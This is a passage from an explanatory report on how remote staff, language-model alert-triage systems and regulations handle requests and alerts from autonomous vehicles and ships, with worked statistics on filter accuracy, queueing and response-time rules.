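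A fleet-wide answer also spreads mistakes across the fleet: if the supervisor marks the wrong district as dark, every car there receives false information at once. A second person should therefore check the message before it goes out, and each car should compare it with what its own cameras show. If the cameras show a green light in a district marked as dark, the company needs to know about the error.

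When requests still exceed capacity, the service has to choose among them. A car in the middle of a junction should come before one at the kerb, and a car blocking a fire engine should come before both. The service should first drop requests from cars that could confidently proceed without help, since on a busy day each one delays a car that cannot move without an answer. A car that can park safely might do so before joining a long queue. Pausing new trips, as Waymo did and as Zoox plans to do when its staff are overloaded, reduces demand, but cars already on the road still have to cross junctions to return to their depots.

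Information about power cuts does not help with other events, such as floods. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that heavy rain flooded streets in the city in November 2026. One car stopped in a flooded crosswalk and another in the middle of a road, and Waymo paused its service there again. It had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May, after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and later paused service in Atlanta for a similar reason. Engadget does not report whether the San Francisco cars were waiting for agents, so the flood may not have caused a queue. Still, it was a second event within a year in which many cars faced the same problem. A company can't prepare a fleet-wide answer for every such event, which is a good reason to have a general procedure that lets a supervisor create one within minutes.

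### A wrong answer about a school bus

Even a prompt answer from remote staff can make matters worse. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes the best-documented case. At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to wait.

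An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office uses the case to challenge the companies' assurance that a vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. It also says the agent may have lacked an American licence or seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The agent's location makes a missing licence less likely, since Waymo's staff with foreign licences work overseas. A slow connection is possible, but Waymo's typical delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still with its signals on. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered that way.

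The car's ability to refuse bad advice may not cover this kind of error. Software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because the cyclist appears in the sensor data. In the Austin case, the agent's answer changed a fact on which the car's decision depended, rather than suggesting a path. Once the car treated the bus as an ordinary vehicle, the lane ahead was clear and the car no longer had to wait. This reading is an inference from the preliminary report, and it would mean that the safeguard against collisions was working but did not apply to this error.

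The wording of the question may have made a mistake more likely, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active. An agent who sees the bus but overlooks the lights gives the same "No" as one who thinks it is a delivery lorry. Two separate questions would take a few seconds longer, but if the first answer was "yes", the software could treat a "no" to the second as less reliable.

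The two possible errors also differ greatly in severity. Waiting for a bus whose signals are off delays some traffic for a minute, while passing a bus that is loading children may kill a child. Under the signal detection rule for weighing errors, the car would stay put on weak evidence and move only on strong evidence. One way to do this is to make the car wait until two agents have both answered "No". If each wrongly gave that answer one time in 50, and their errors were independent, both would do so one time in 2,500. The real improvement would be smaller because they would be looking at the same pictures, but questions about school buses are rare enough that the extra work would be manageable.

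Waymo measures its agents on correctness and on how long they take, and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. These rules can conflict when the queue is long, because an agent hurrying to clear it has less time to look for a school bus's stop arm at the edge of the picture. Companies therefore need to address slow answers and wrong answers together. They could, for instance, exempt questions about children and emergency vehicles from their time targets.

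Mistakes by remote staff cannot explain the whole problem with school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix, which it said it completed in November 2025. A year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. New driving software cannot correct a remote agent who wrongly tells a car that no school bus is there, so the investigators will have to separate those cases from the ones in which a car moved off by itself.

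## Language models that sort and explain alerts, 2024 to 2026

A remote agent has to look at each request to tell whether it needs her help. Since 2024, engineers have tried giving part of that work to large language models. These programs, trained on huge amounts of text, can read an alert, compare it with written records and answer in ordinary language. The most detailed account of such a system in daily use comes from cloud computing at an internet company with hundreds of millions of users.

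### How AlertGuardian sorts alerts

The company runs more than 200 systems, and over 70 per cent of them fired at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. *AlertGuardian* describes software that deals with them in five steps:

1. A small model removes noise, one minute of alerts at a time. Engineers add an artificial alert that fires every minute whatever happens, and the model learns which real alerts keep appearing beside it. Alerts that closely resemble the artificial one count as noise.
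2. For each remaining alert, the software searches the company's documents for an explanation of the rule that fired and for records of similar incidents.
3. A language model considers these alerts and documents together and judges whether anybody needs to act. If not, the engineers hear nothing.
4. If somebody does need to act, the model writes a summary with the probable cause, the reasoning, a proposed remedy and links to the documents.
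5. Every half hour, language models examine the rules that caused the noise and propose changes, such as merging two rules that detect the same fault or raising a limit on processor load from 40 to 60 per cent. Software tests each change on past alerts, and an engineer accepts or rejects it.

The first step does not use language models because they would be too slow and expensive for so many alerts. The small model takes less than a fifth of a second.

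It also treats an alert that never stops as unimportant, which is usually right but would have been dangerous at Fort Totten. To learn from fewer examples, the software replaces identifiers, such as a machine's number, with a common label. This raised the share of alerts it removed from about 90 to 95 per cent. On the Washington Metro, the same step could have given the track circuit that failed to detect a train the same label as the hundred or so that flickered every day.

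The engineers were wary of changing rules permanently. They accepted 375 of 1,174 proposals (32 per cent), and the acceptance rate varied by type of change.

| Proposed change | Proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a duplicate rule | 194 | 81% |
| Combine similar rules | 385 | 29% |
| Adjust a threshold | 310 | 25% |
| Add a time condition | 285 | 11% |

The software is supposed to submit only proposals that would have kept every critical alert in its records, so the two-thirds that engineers turned down should have looked safe on past data. Such changes can still fail later. A rule that ignores a nightly burst of alerts, for instance, works only until somebody moves the nightly restart or a real fault happens at the same hour.

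### What the 98 per cent measures

On one gaming platform, the first step cut the daily total from 300,000 alerts to about 15,000. That is still about ten a minute, a hundred times the plant industry's limit for one operator, so engineers depend on the language model to decide which alerts to withhold. According to *AlertGuardian*, 98 per cent of the model's decisions about whether action was needed were correct. In a test on recorded alerts from the same platform, the figure was 98.5 per cent, but it fell to 86.5 per cent when the model could not consult the company's documents.

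The researchers judged these decisions by comparing them with engineers' incident reports. This is a sensible standard, but the reports cover only incidents that somebody noticed. If the software hid an early sign of a fault that nobody recorded, the researchers would count that decision as correct.

The accuracy figure also counts the times the software correctly stayed silent, which can hide misses when few alerts matter. The platform had 138 incidents in nine days, so software that always stayed silent would probably have scored below 98 per cent, but the figure does not show how many of the errors were misses.

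For the noise filter, the researchers report an F1 score of 0.92 on critical alerts. F1 combines precision, the share of retained alerts that were critical, with recall, the share of critical alerts that the filter retained:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter could score 0.92 while keeping every critical alert, or while losing 15 per cent of them.

The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21. This is the most useful result because it concerns the service rather than the alerts. However, it comes from comparing recovery times before and after the change in a pilot of a few months. Engineers also changed nearly 100 rules during the pilot, so other improvements may have contributed.

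Cloud computing suits this method unusually well. Its alerts are already text, its failures are frequent enough to learn from, and engineers can often restart a faulty server. The software works in one-minute batches, a delay that matters more for a taxi, which travels more than 800 metres in a minute at 50 kilometres an hour.

### Several models for one alert

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the investigation of a security alert among several language models. One selects the relevant checks, others carry them out by querying company records, and a final one weighs the findings and writes a report. If an employee seems to have logged in from two places, the system checks whether the places are more than 500 miles apart and whether anyone could have travelled between them in time. The system escalates the alert if even one finding is suspicious.

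| Design | F1 on alerts needing action | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no access to records | 0.61 | 28 seconds |
| One model that can query records | 0.66 | 45 seconds |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 152 seconds |

The extra time limits where a company can use it. Investigating all 300,000 of the gaming platform's daily alerts at 152 seconds each would take about 530 copies running around the clock, compared with 26 for the 15,000 that remain after the low-compute filter.

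Wei and colleagues also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9 per cent with the better single model to 14.2 per cent with CORTEX. However, they define false positives as alerts that the system wrongly judged to need no action, which are normally called misses. Read literally, the figure means that about one in seven of the alerts CORTEX dismissed was real. The definition may be a slip, but a buyer would need to know, because a rate that is tolerable for false alarms might be disastrous for misses. The researchers list recall among their measures but give no value for it.

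According to the security survey by Ndichu and colleagues, filters in production typically have to miss fewer than 2 per cent of real attacks. Some of the 87 core studies it covers report much better results. One system, developed by a team that included one of the survey's authors, caught 99.6 per cent of highly critical alerts at a single organisation. Another, DeepCASE, cut analysts' workload by about 90 per cent and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001 per cent of cases.

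These rates come from different organisations and use different definitions of a serious alert, so they cannot be used to determine which design is best. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that combines analysts' real decisions with records of their investigations over a long period. They also found that a small minority of the studies had tested a system in production.

### Checking what the filter hid

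An operator can investigate a false alarm and find the filter's mistake, but nothing on her screen shows when the filter has hidden a real alert. Unless somebody searches the record for the missing alert, she will learn of it only if the hazard later causes visible harm, and perhaps not even then.

The company can instead check a random sample of what the filter hid. Suppose that reviewers examine 3,000 of the 285,000 alerts hidden each day on the gaming platform and find that none was real. If a share p of the hidden alerts were real, the chance of finding none in n checks would be

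(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives approximately 3 / n as the largest share compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 checks, that is 0.1 per cent, so the filter could still be hiding as many as 285 real alerts a day.

| Random checks, none real | Highest plausible share | Real alerts hidden per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 2,850 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 285 |
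| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 28 |

The 3,000 checks take 50 hours at one minute each. The calculation also assumes reviewers recognise every real alert they see. If they recognise only half, the limits double.

Random checks are even less adequate when real alerts are rare. If one alert in 10,000 were real, as in the security centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the platform's 300,000 daily alerts would include 30 real ones. A filter that missed 2 per cent of these would hide about one every two days. To show that the filter missed no more than 2 per cent, reviewers would have to check about 1.4 million hidden alerts, or five days' worth, and find no real ones. A random audit can therefore reveal that a filter has failed badly, but not that it meets the 2 per cent limit.

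A better way to test that limit is to give the filter alerts already known to be real. If it passes all of about 150 such alerts, its miss rate for alerts of that kind is below 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A taxi company could use recorded scenes of cyclists in reflective jackets. But this test covers only hazards that people have already recognised, so the company would still need random checks. Preferably, it would add extra checks for alerts that the filter nearly passed or had never seen before.

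The company would also have to repeat the tests. Ndichu and colleagues warn of "suppression drift" in systems that learn from analysts' decisions. If tired analysts dismiss a type of alert too readily, the software can learn to hide it, and the analysts then have no chance to correct the mistake.

### A fast detector and a slow judge

A message such as "unfamiliar input" gives a language model almost no information. On a vehicle, the model needs a description of the scene and time to produce an answer while the vehicle is moving. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) address the delay with two models that work at different speeds.

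The fast one turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that scenes with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the new list with those stored from earlier, uneventful trips. In the simplest version,

anomaly score = −(similarity to the most similar stored scene)

An engineer calibrates the detector's threshold on ordinary scenes. The detector runs 20 times a second on the robot's own computer. This is 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet, so a GPT-4 query would take about 18 seconds.

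When the score passes the threshold, a larger language model reads a description of the scene and decides whether the anomaly matters. If a delivery drone finds burning debris on its landing pad, the model can divert it to a field. If the anomaly is harmless, the drone continues. Until the model responds, the controller keeps the drone where it can still either continue or divert, allowing for the longest time the response is expected to take.

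At 50 kilometres an hour, the taxi approaching silver foil would travel 42 metres in the three seconds a model took to determine whether the foil mattered, and would need another 16 metres to brake. If the foil is less than 58 metres away, the taxi has to start slowing before the answer arrives. A correct answer could still spare the operator an interruption.

Sinha and colleagues tested the design on written scenarios, simulated and real drones, and simulated recreations of real self-driving car failures. They report that the fast detector recognised anomalies better than GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. The large model is therefore more useful for judging an anomaly's consequences than for noticing it. However, it receives only the scenes that the fast detector flags. It would not have received the scene with the pedestrian lying in front of the Volkswagen, because the monitor stopped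 flagging the pedestrian once the scene counted as known.

At sea, a similar arrangement can cover the time before a person responds to an alert. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The model receives a camera view marked with several possible paths, which other software has already checked to ensure they stay in safe water. After an alert, the model chooses one cautious path, or stops the ship if it is uncertain. The ship follows that choice until the operator takes over or the alert clears. This is one possible way to handle an unanswered alert, which the 2010 bridge standard left unresolved.

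Road vehicles have less time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut this time to about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than their unoptimised version, partly by storing the model's numbers less precisely. With one such storage method, however, the model found only 10.6 per cent of anomalies. A company that compressed its model to meet a deadline would have to retest how many anomalies the model misses, as well as how fast it runs.

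Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, present a model that checks whether a car responded properly to an odd scene. For example, driving past a stop sign painted on a billboard is correct, but braking to a halt for it on a motorway is not. The model uses the start of a video to predict what a careful driver would do, then compares that with what the car did.

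On 235 computer-generated clips, the two-step monitor caught 85 of 110 wrong responses and raised 15 false alarms on 125 correct ones. A model that judged each video in one step caught 59 and raised nine false alarms. In a variant that used a hand-picked decision time for each clip, the two-step monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions. It caught only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose in use, although these failures are usually more dangerous.

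That variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, during which a taxi at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 650 metres. The monitor also needs a record of what the car did, so it might be more useful for choosing recordings for safety engineers to review. Its 12 per cent false alarm rate applies only to strange scenes, because even the "normal" clips showed them.

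### Explanations and confidence scores

An operator who receives a reason with an alert can check it. If the reason is "the object is flat and has not moved", she knows where to look, and she can reject the conclusion if the picture shows a wheel turning. Ndichu and colleagues add that unexplained filtering can lead analysts to trust a system too much or not at all. They favour explanations of what would have changed the result, such as "this login would not have caused an alert from the office network", because these help analysts decide what to investigate next.

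The studies with people mainly measure speed and usage. In a Microsoft trial that Ndichu and colleagues summarise, 149 novice analysts worked about 26 per cent faster with the company's AI assistant and were 7 per cent more accurate. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and the trial was not blinded. In a separate ten-month study, 45 analysts in a working security centre used GPT-4 mostly to understand commands and edit text, and seldom to make high-stakes decisions. Neither result shows whether explanations help people catch a filter's mistakes.

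A clear explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) cites earlier research in which people overtrusted models that seemed easy to interpret, even when the predictions were unreliable. In work by Ndichu and colleagues, a system's explanations of computer logs earned between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5 from six experts, but its F1 score on a separate anomaly detection test was no higher than 0.45. The two tests measured different tasks, but they suggest that readers' approval of a model's explanations is a poor guide to how well it detects problems.

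A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and Conklin and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not. Their submarine design still relies partly on people reading the model's reasoning. Depending on the risk and the crew's workload, a sailor checks only the riskiest step, reads the whole chain of reasoning or sends it to a team on shore. This saves time, but finding no fault in one step does not show that the conclusion is right. For a taxi, the camera image is better evidence than the model's description of it.

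A confidence score is shorter than an explanation and easier to test. It is calibrated if, among alerts marked 30 per cent, about 30 in 100 turn out to be real. Cleland-Huang and colleagues' framework for teams of people and drones includes indicators of how reliable the machine's decisions are in the current conditions. But even a calibrated score can mislead an operator about what to do, because a 10 per cent chance of a fallen cyclist looks low but still requires a response.

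Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore propose showing the score with a recommendation based on the cost of each error. They count a missed attack as ten times as costly as a false alarm, so by the cost rule from signal detection theory the analyst should investigate anything above 1 / 11, or about 9 per cent. They simulated three kinds of display using recorded network traffic. With one of their two detection models, the results were:

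| Simulated analyst investigates | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Above 70%, using uncalibrated scores | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Above 9%, using calibrated scores | 77 | 18,007 |

Missed attacks fell sharply, but no analyst saw any of these displays. The researchers assumed that a misleading score would make people wait for 70 per cent before acting, and that a good recommendation would make them act at 9 per cent. Most of the improvement presumably comes from that lower threshold, which software could apply without showing anybody a score. The researchers also added a rule to investigate alerts marked as highly uncertain, between 45 and 55 per cent, but it could not change any decision in the third case because those alerts were already above the threshold.

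The human study, which is still only planned, would give 25 students and 15 practitioners the same alerts under each display and record their errors and response times. That could show whether people follow the recommendation at 9 per cent or dismiss it as too cautious. To test whether written explanations create unwarranted trust, researchers would also have to include some fluent but wrong explanations and count how often people accept them.

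## What rules require of alerts to remote operators, 2021 to 2026

Companies mostly decide which alerts reach their remote staff and how long a vehicle waits for an answer. Since 2021, lawmakers have begun to set conditions. Nearly all the new rules require a person to be available, but few limit how long that person may take to respond.

### Alerts in the code for autonomous ships

The most detailed rules on alerts apply at sea. In May 2026 IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) for cargo ships on which software or people ashore do work that a crew would otherwise do. The code devotes a chapter to alert management. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" where a binding code would use "shall". It covers ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of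 the International Code* (2026).

IMO expects to adopt a binding version of its voluntary code by July 2030 at the latest, and it would apply from January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Governments are meant to collect experience with the voluntary code first. DNV, a ship classification society, reports in its summary *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that the 2032 date may slip and that IMO could adopt the binding version before governments finish collecting this experience.

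The alert chapter extends the 2010 bridge standard, including its aim of one alert per situation, to operations centres on land. Designers should keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. Each alert should let the operator "sufficiently understand the consequences of the situation and determine appropriate actions", which a novelty score alone would not do.

Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to silence or acknowledge its alerts, although other desks may display them. The master should receive alerts at all times. A desk that handles several ships should sort its alerts by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another desk. If a fire breaks out on one of four ships, for example, the operator can give the other three to a colleague.

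The code lists events that should raise an alert:

- the ship enters a fallback state, which is a safer condition chosen in advance, or recognises that it needs to
- the ship leaves its approved operating conditions and cannot reach a fallback state
- equipment fails in a way that significantly raises the risk, for instance by removing a backup
- a critical system is about to leave the conditions for which engineers designed it
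- the operations centre has a problem of its own, such as a power failure.

Several of these are assurance alerts. Losing one of two steering pumps may not affect the voyage that day, but the ship may have been approved on the assumption that both worked.

An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should always count as an alarm, the class that requires immediate action. The San Francisco blackout shows why a problem shared by several vehicles deserves more attention than the same problem in one. But applied literally, the rule would require an alarm for a patch of mist over five ships, even if the mist would warrant only a caution for each ship alone. That conflicts with the aim of keeping high-priority alerts few. A centre could reduce the harm by sending one alarm for the whole group.

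### The master's power to intervene

Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it. The master should be on board if anyone else is, but otherwise may work from the operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time.

The master should be able to intervene when necessary. For navigation, the override should be simple to operate, work independently of the system it overrides and give control immediately.

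The code recommends giving operators "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take over. It also recommends software that lets them take control "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption". It doesn't specify either period in seconds or minutes.

The missing number could matter even at the speed of a ship. Two ships that approach head-on at 12 knots each will cover the three nautical miles between them in seven and a half minutes. Suppose that one ship's camera system is close to its visibility limit and sends a warning, which nobody answers. Under the bridge standard, the warning may take up to five minutes to repeat or become an alarm. The operator would then have two and a half minutes to find out about the other ship and turn her own. (A collision alert would itself be an alarm, and would sound continuously from the start.)

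Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, identifies a contradiction in the code, which defines autonomous systems as ones that determine their actions without human intervention yet requires human oversight. Friedman, a specialist in the law of the sea, worked from a late draft and doubted that any function could be completely autonomous under it.

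The contradiction is partly one of wording, since a system can steer by itself for hours while a person remains ready to take over. The adopted text also allows remote operators to fill posts in a ship's minimum crew. But Friedman's doubt points to a practical difficulty, because under the code operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over an autonomous function, and people find it hard to stay prepared when nothing happens for hours. The code's only guidance on this is that watch duties should be designed to keep operators attentive.

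### When nobody on shore answers

A ship should enter a fallback state when it can no longer stay within its approved operating conditions and, when necessary, after its connection to shore fails. Designers have to choose these states beforehand, assess their risks and show that the states prevent the situation from getting worse. Anchoring could be one, and the code recommends anchors that software or a remote operator can release.

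An alert can also go unanswered while the ship has a perfect connection and is within its limits. If the only operator on duty faints, for example, the ship may keep sailing while its alerts sound. For most alerts, the code has no separate rule for this and relies on the repetition and escalation in the bridge standard. Designers can close this gap by making a response within a set time one of the ship's operating conditions, so that a missed response triggers the fallback.

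The code is more specific about fire. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should start automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. On a ship without a crew, this works only if someone on shore can hear the alarm.

### How many ships for one operator?

IMO does not limit the number of ships per operator. It leaves that decision to flag states, the countries where ships are registered, and gives them several opportunities to make it.

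An operations centre needs a certificate and a crewing document for every ship it controls. If it controls several, it also needs an overall staffing plan, approved by each flag state that issued one of those documents. The application for a ship's approval must divide tasks between people and machines in enough detail for officials to judge the operators' workload. IMO gives the example of a centre approved for one ship, where adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

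The centre's record has a space for limits, including any on the "human element" or the number of control stations. One country could therefore set a limit of three ships per operator while another allowed ten. IMO's template for describing a ship's operations includes a numerical limit on traffic (no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles) but no numerical limit for the operator.

The trial period could supply one. Ships and centres should keep electronic records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct how people and software ran the ship. A flag state could use these records to measure how quickly operators answered and whether they slowed down when they had more ships. DNV also reports that IMO plans to finish alert standards for engine control rooms by 2028, because alarms can overwhelm the people working there in a crisis.

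### Germany's technical supervisor

Remote operators have less time to respond to road vehicles than to ships, so Germany requires a driverless vehicle to stop before it requests help. Its law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

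Under the German law, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and a car could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must first enter a "minimal-risk" state, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. It must then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the car must not carry it out. The car must also report its own faults without delay and enter the minimal-risk state if it loses the radio link.

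The law requires the car to notify the supervisor with "sufficient" time in reserve but does not define that in seconds. The lack of a set time matters less because a car that has already stopped safely can wait for the supervisor. The remaining risk is that it has stopped in a bad place, or that many cars have stopped at once.

### California's 30 seconds

The California DMV announced new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes them as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Digital Policy Alert reports that the emergency-response provisions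 have applied since 1 July 2026.

The 30 seconds start when a firefighter calls the company, not when a car asks its own remote staff for help, so the limit would not have shortened the queue of confirmation requests during the blackout. It would have helped a fire crew that needed somebody to move a stationary car. The limit also covers only the response to the call, so an agent might answer in ten seconds and then take ten minutes to clear the road.

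Emergency officials can also send a message to a whole fleet. In its January draft of the rules, the California DMV (2026) described a geofencing message, which marks an area that a company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid. The message works only if the vehicles can leave without each needing an agent's help.

The regulations set licensing and training standards for remote staff, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. Companies must give the DMV more data on immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed or area when public safety requires it. The DMV could use these powers to control remote staff's workload indirectly. If immobilised vehicles became more common as a fleet grew, it could limit the fleet without knowing how many requests each agent handled. But the number of immobilised vehicles would not show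 whether the cause was a long queue of requests or something else, such as a flat battery.

Police may now issue a notice when a driverless vehicle seems to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. Koopman, a safety expert, told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that the public record of violations might change its behaviour.

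### The United Nations' ten seconds

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver sits behind the wheel. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand", which must become more insistent if the driver does not react. If the driver still does not take over, the car starts slowing to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the demand began. It may start earlier after a severe failure.

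This rule sets a time for the person and an action for the machine. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and the machine must drive it safely throughout. Ten seconds would be a poor guide to how long a remote operator needs, because the driver is already in the car and facing the road.

A broader UN regulation, which would also cover driverless vehicles, was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety case and safety management system.

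### Article 14 and over-reliance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets human oversight rules for "high-risk" AI systems across industries. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect faults, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state.

Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. An operator who assumes the fleet has no problems because a filtered screen shows none is over-relying. Awareness does little to prevent this, however. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students often acted on fairly reliable alarms without checking them, although they knew exactly how often the alarms were wrong. A company could warn its staff about automation bias without changing what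 they do at the end of a long shift.

Article 14's one numerical requirement is that, for some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles the suggestion that two agents should confirm there is no school bus. Article 14 does not specify how long the check should take.

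The high-risk duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. For AI built into certain regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most autonomous vehicles. The Act leaves motor vehicles, trains, marine equipment and unmanned aircraft to their own safety laws, which already require official approval before sale. When the EU writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements into account. A driverless taxi's alerts therefore fall under vehicle law, while software that controls a city's traffic lights may fall under Article 14.

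### A person on duty may still answer too late

The rules differ widely in how precisely they treat time.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Limit on a person's response |
|---|---|---|
| IMO's code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since July 2026 | "Ample time", with no number |
| Germany's autonomous driving law | Binding since July 2021 | "Sufficient" time, with no number |
| California's emergency-response rules | Binding since July 2026 | 30 seconds to respond to a first responder's call |
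| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Normally at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None |

A rule that requires an operator to be available does not ensure a prompt response. Suppose one operator is always at her desk and receives 40 requests an hour, each of which takes her a minute on average. She is free for 20 minutes of every hour, but if the requests arrive at random and vary in length, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of two minutes before she starts on one. She starts on only about 44 per cent of requests within 30 seconds, and one in eight waits more than five minutes.

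Regulators have a reasonable case for not setting a single limit on operator response time. A container ship in open water, a ferry-sized vessel in a harbour and a taxi at a junction need very different response times. IMO wanted its code to be independent of any particular technology and to avoid the "unintended placement of regulatory barriers". A fixed limit could also create a false sense of safety, because no human response time is short enough for every emergency. On this view, the fallback state is the important protection, and the operator's response matters mainly for getting the vehicle moving again.

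Critics reply that a company can then describe almost any staffing level as adequate. In its letters to the companies, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) compared remote assistants to airline dispatchers, whose profession is regulated. It objected that no minimum standard governed the delay in sending driving data to remote staff, and that no federal or state law explicitly required those staff to be sober. After the letters, California adopted licensing and training standards that address part of this criticism within the state.

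The critics are right that the rules lack numbers, but a limit on signal delay would not prevent the much longer waits that a queue can cause. A limit on vehicles per operator would be easier to inspect, but workload also depends on how often the vehicles need help. Ten cars that each need help once a day are less work than two that each need it every five minutes.

A more useful rule would cover the whole wait, from the vehicle's request to the person's answer, and would apply to the busiest hour as well as the average one. It might require answers to 95 per cent of requests within a time that the company justified for each type of question. If no answer came in that time, the vehicle would have to act by itself, as a car does under the UN regulation. Regulators would also need to count wrong answers, because a time limit alone would encourage operators to rush.
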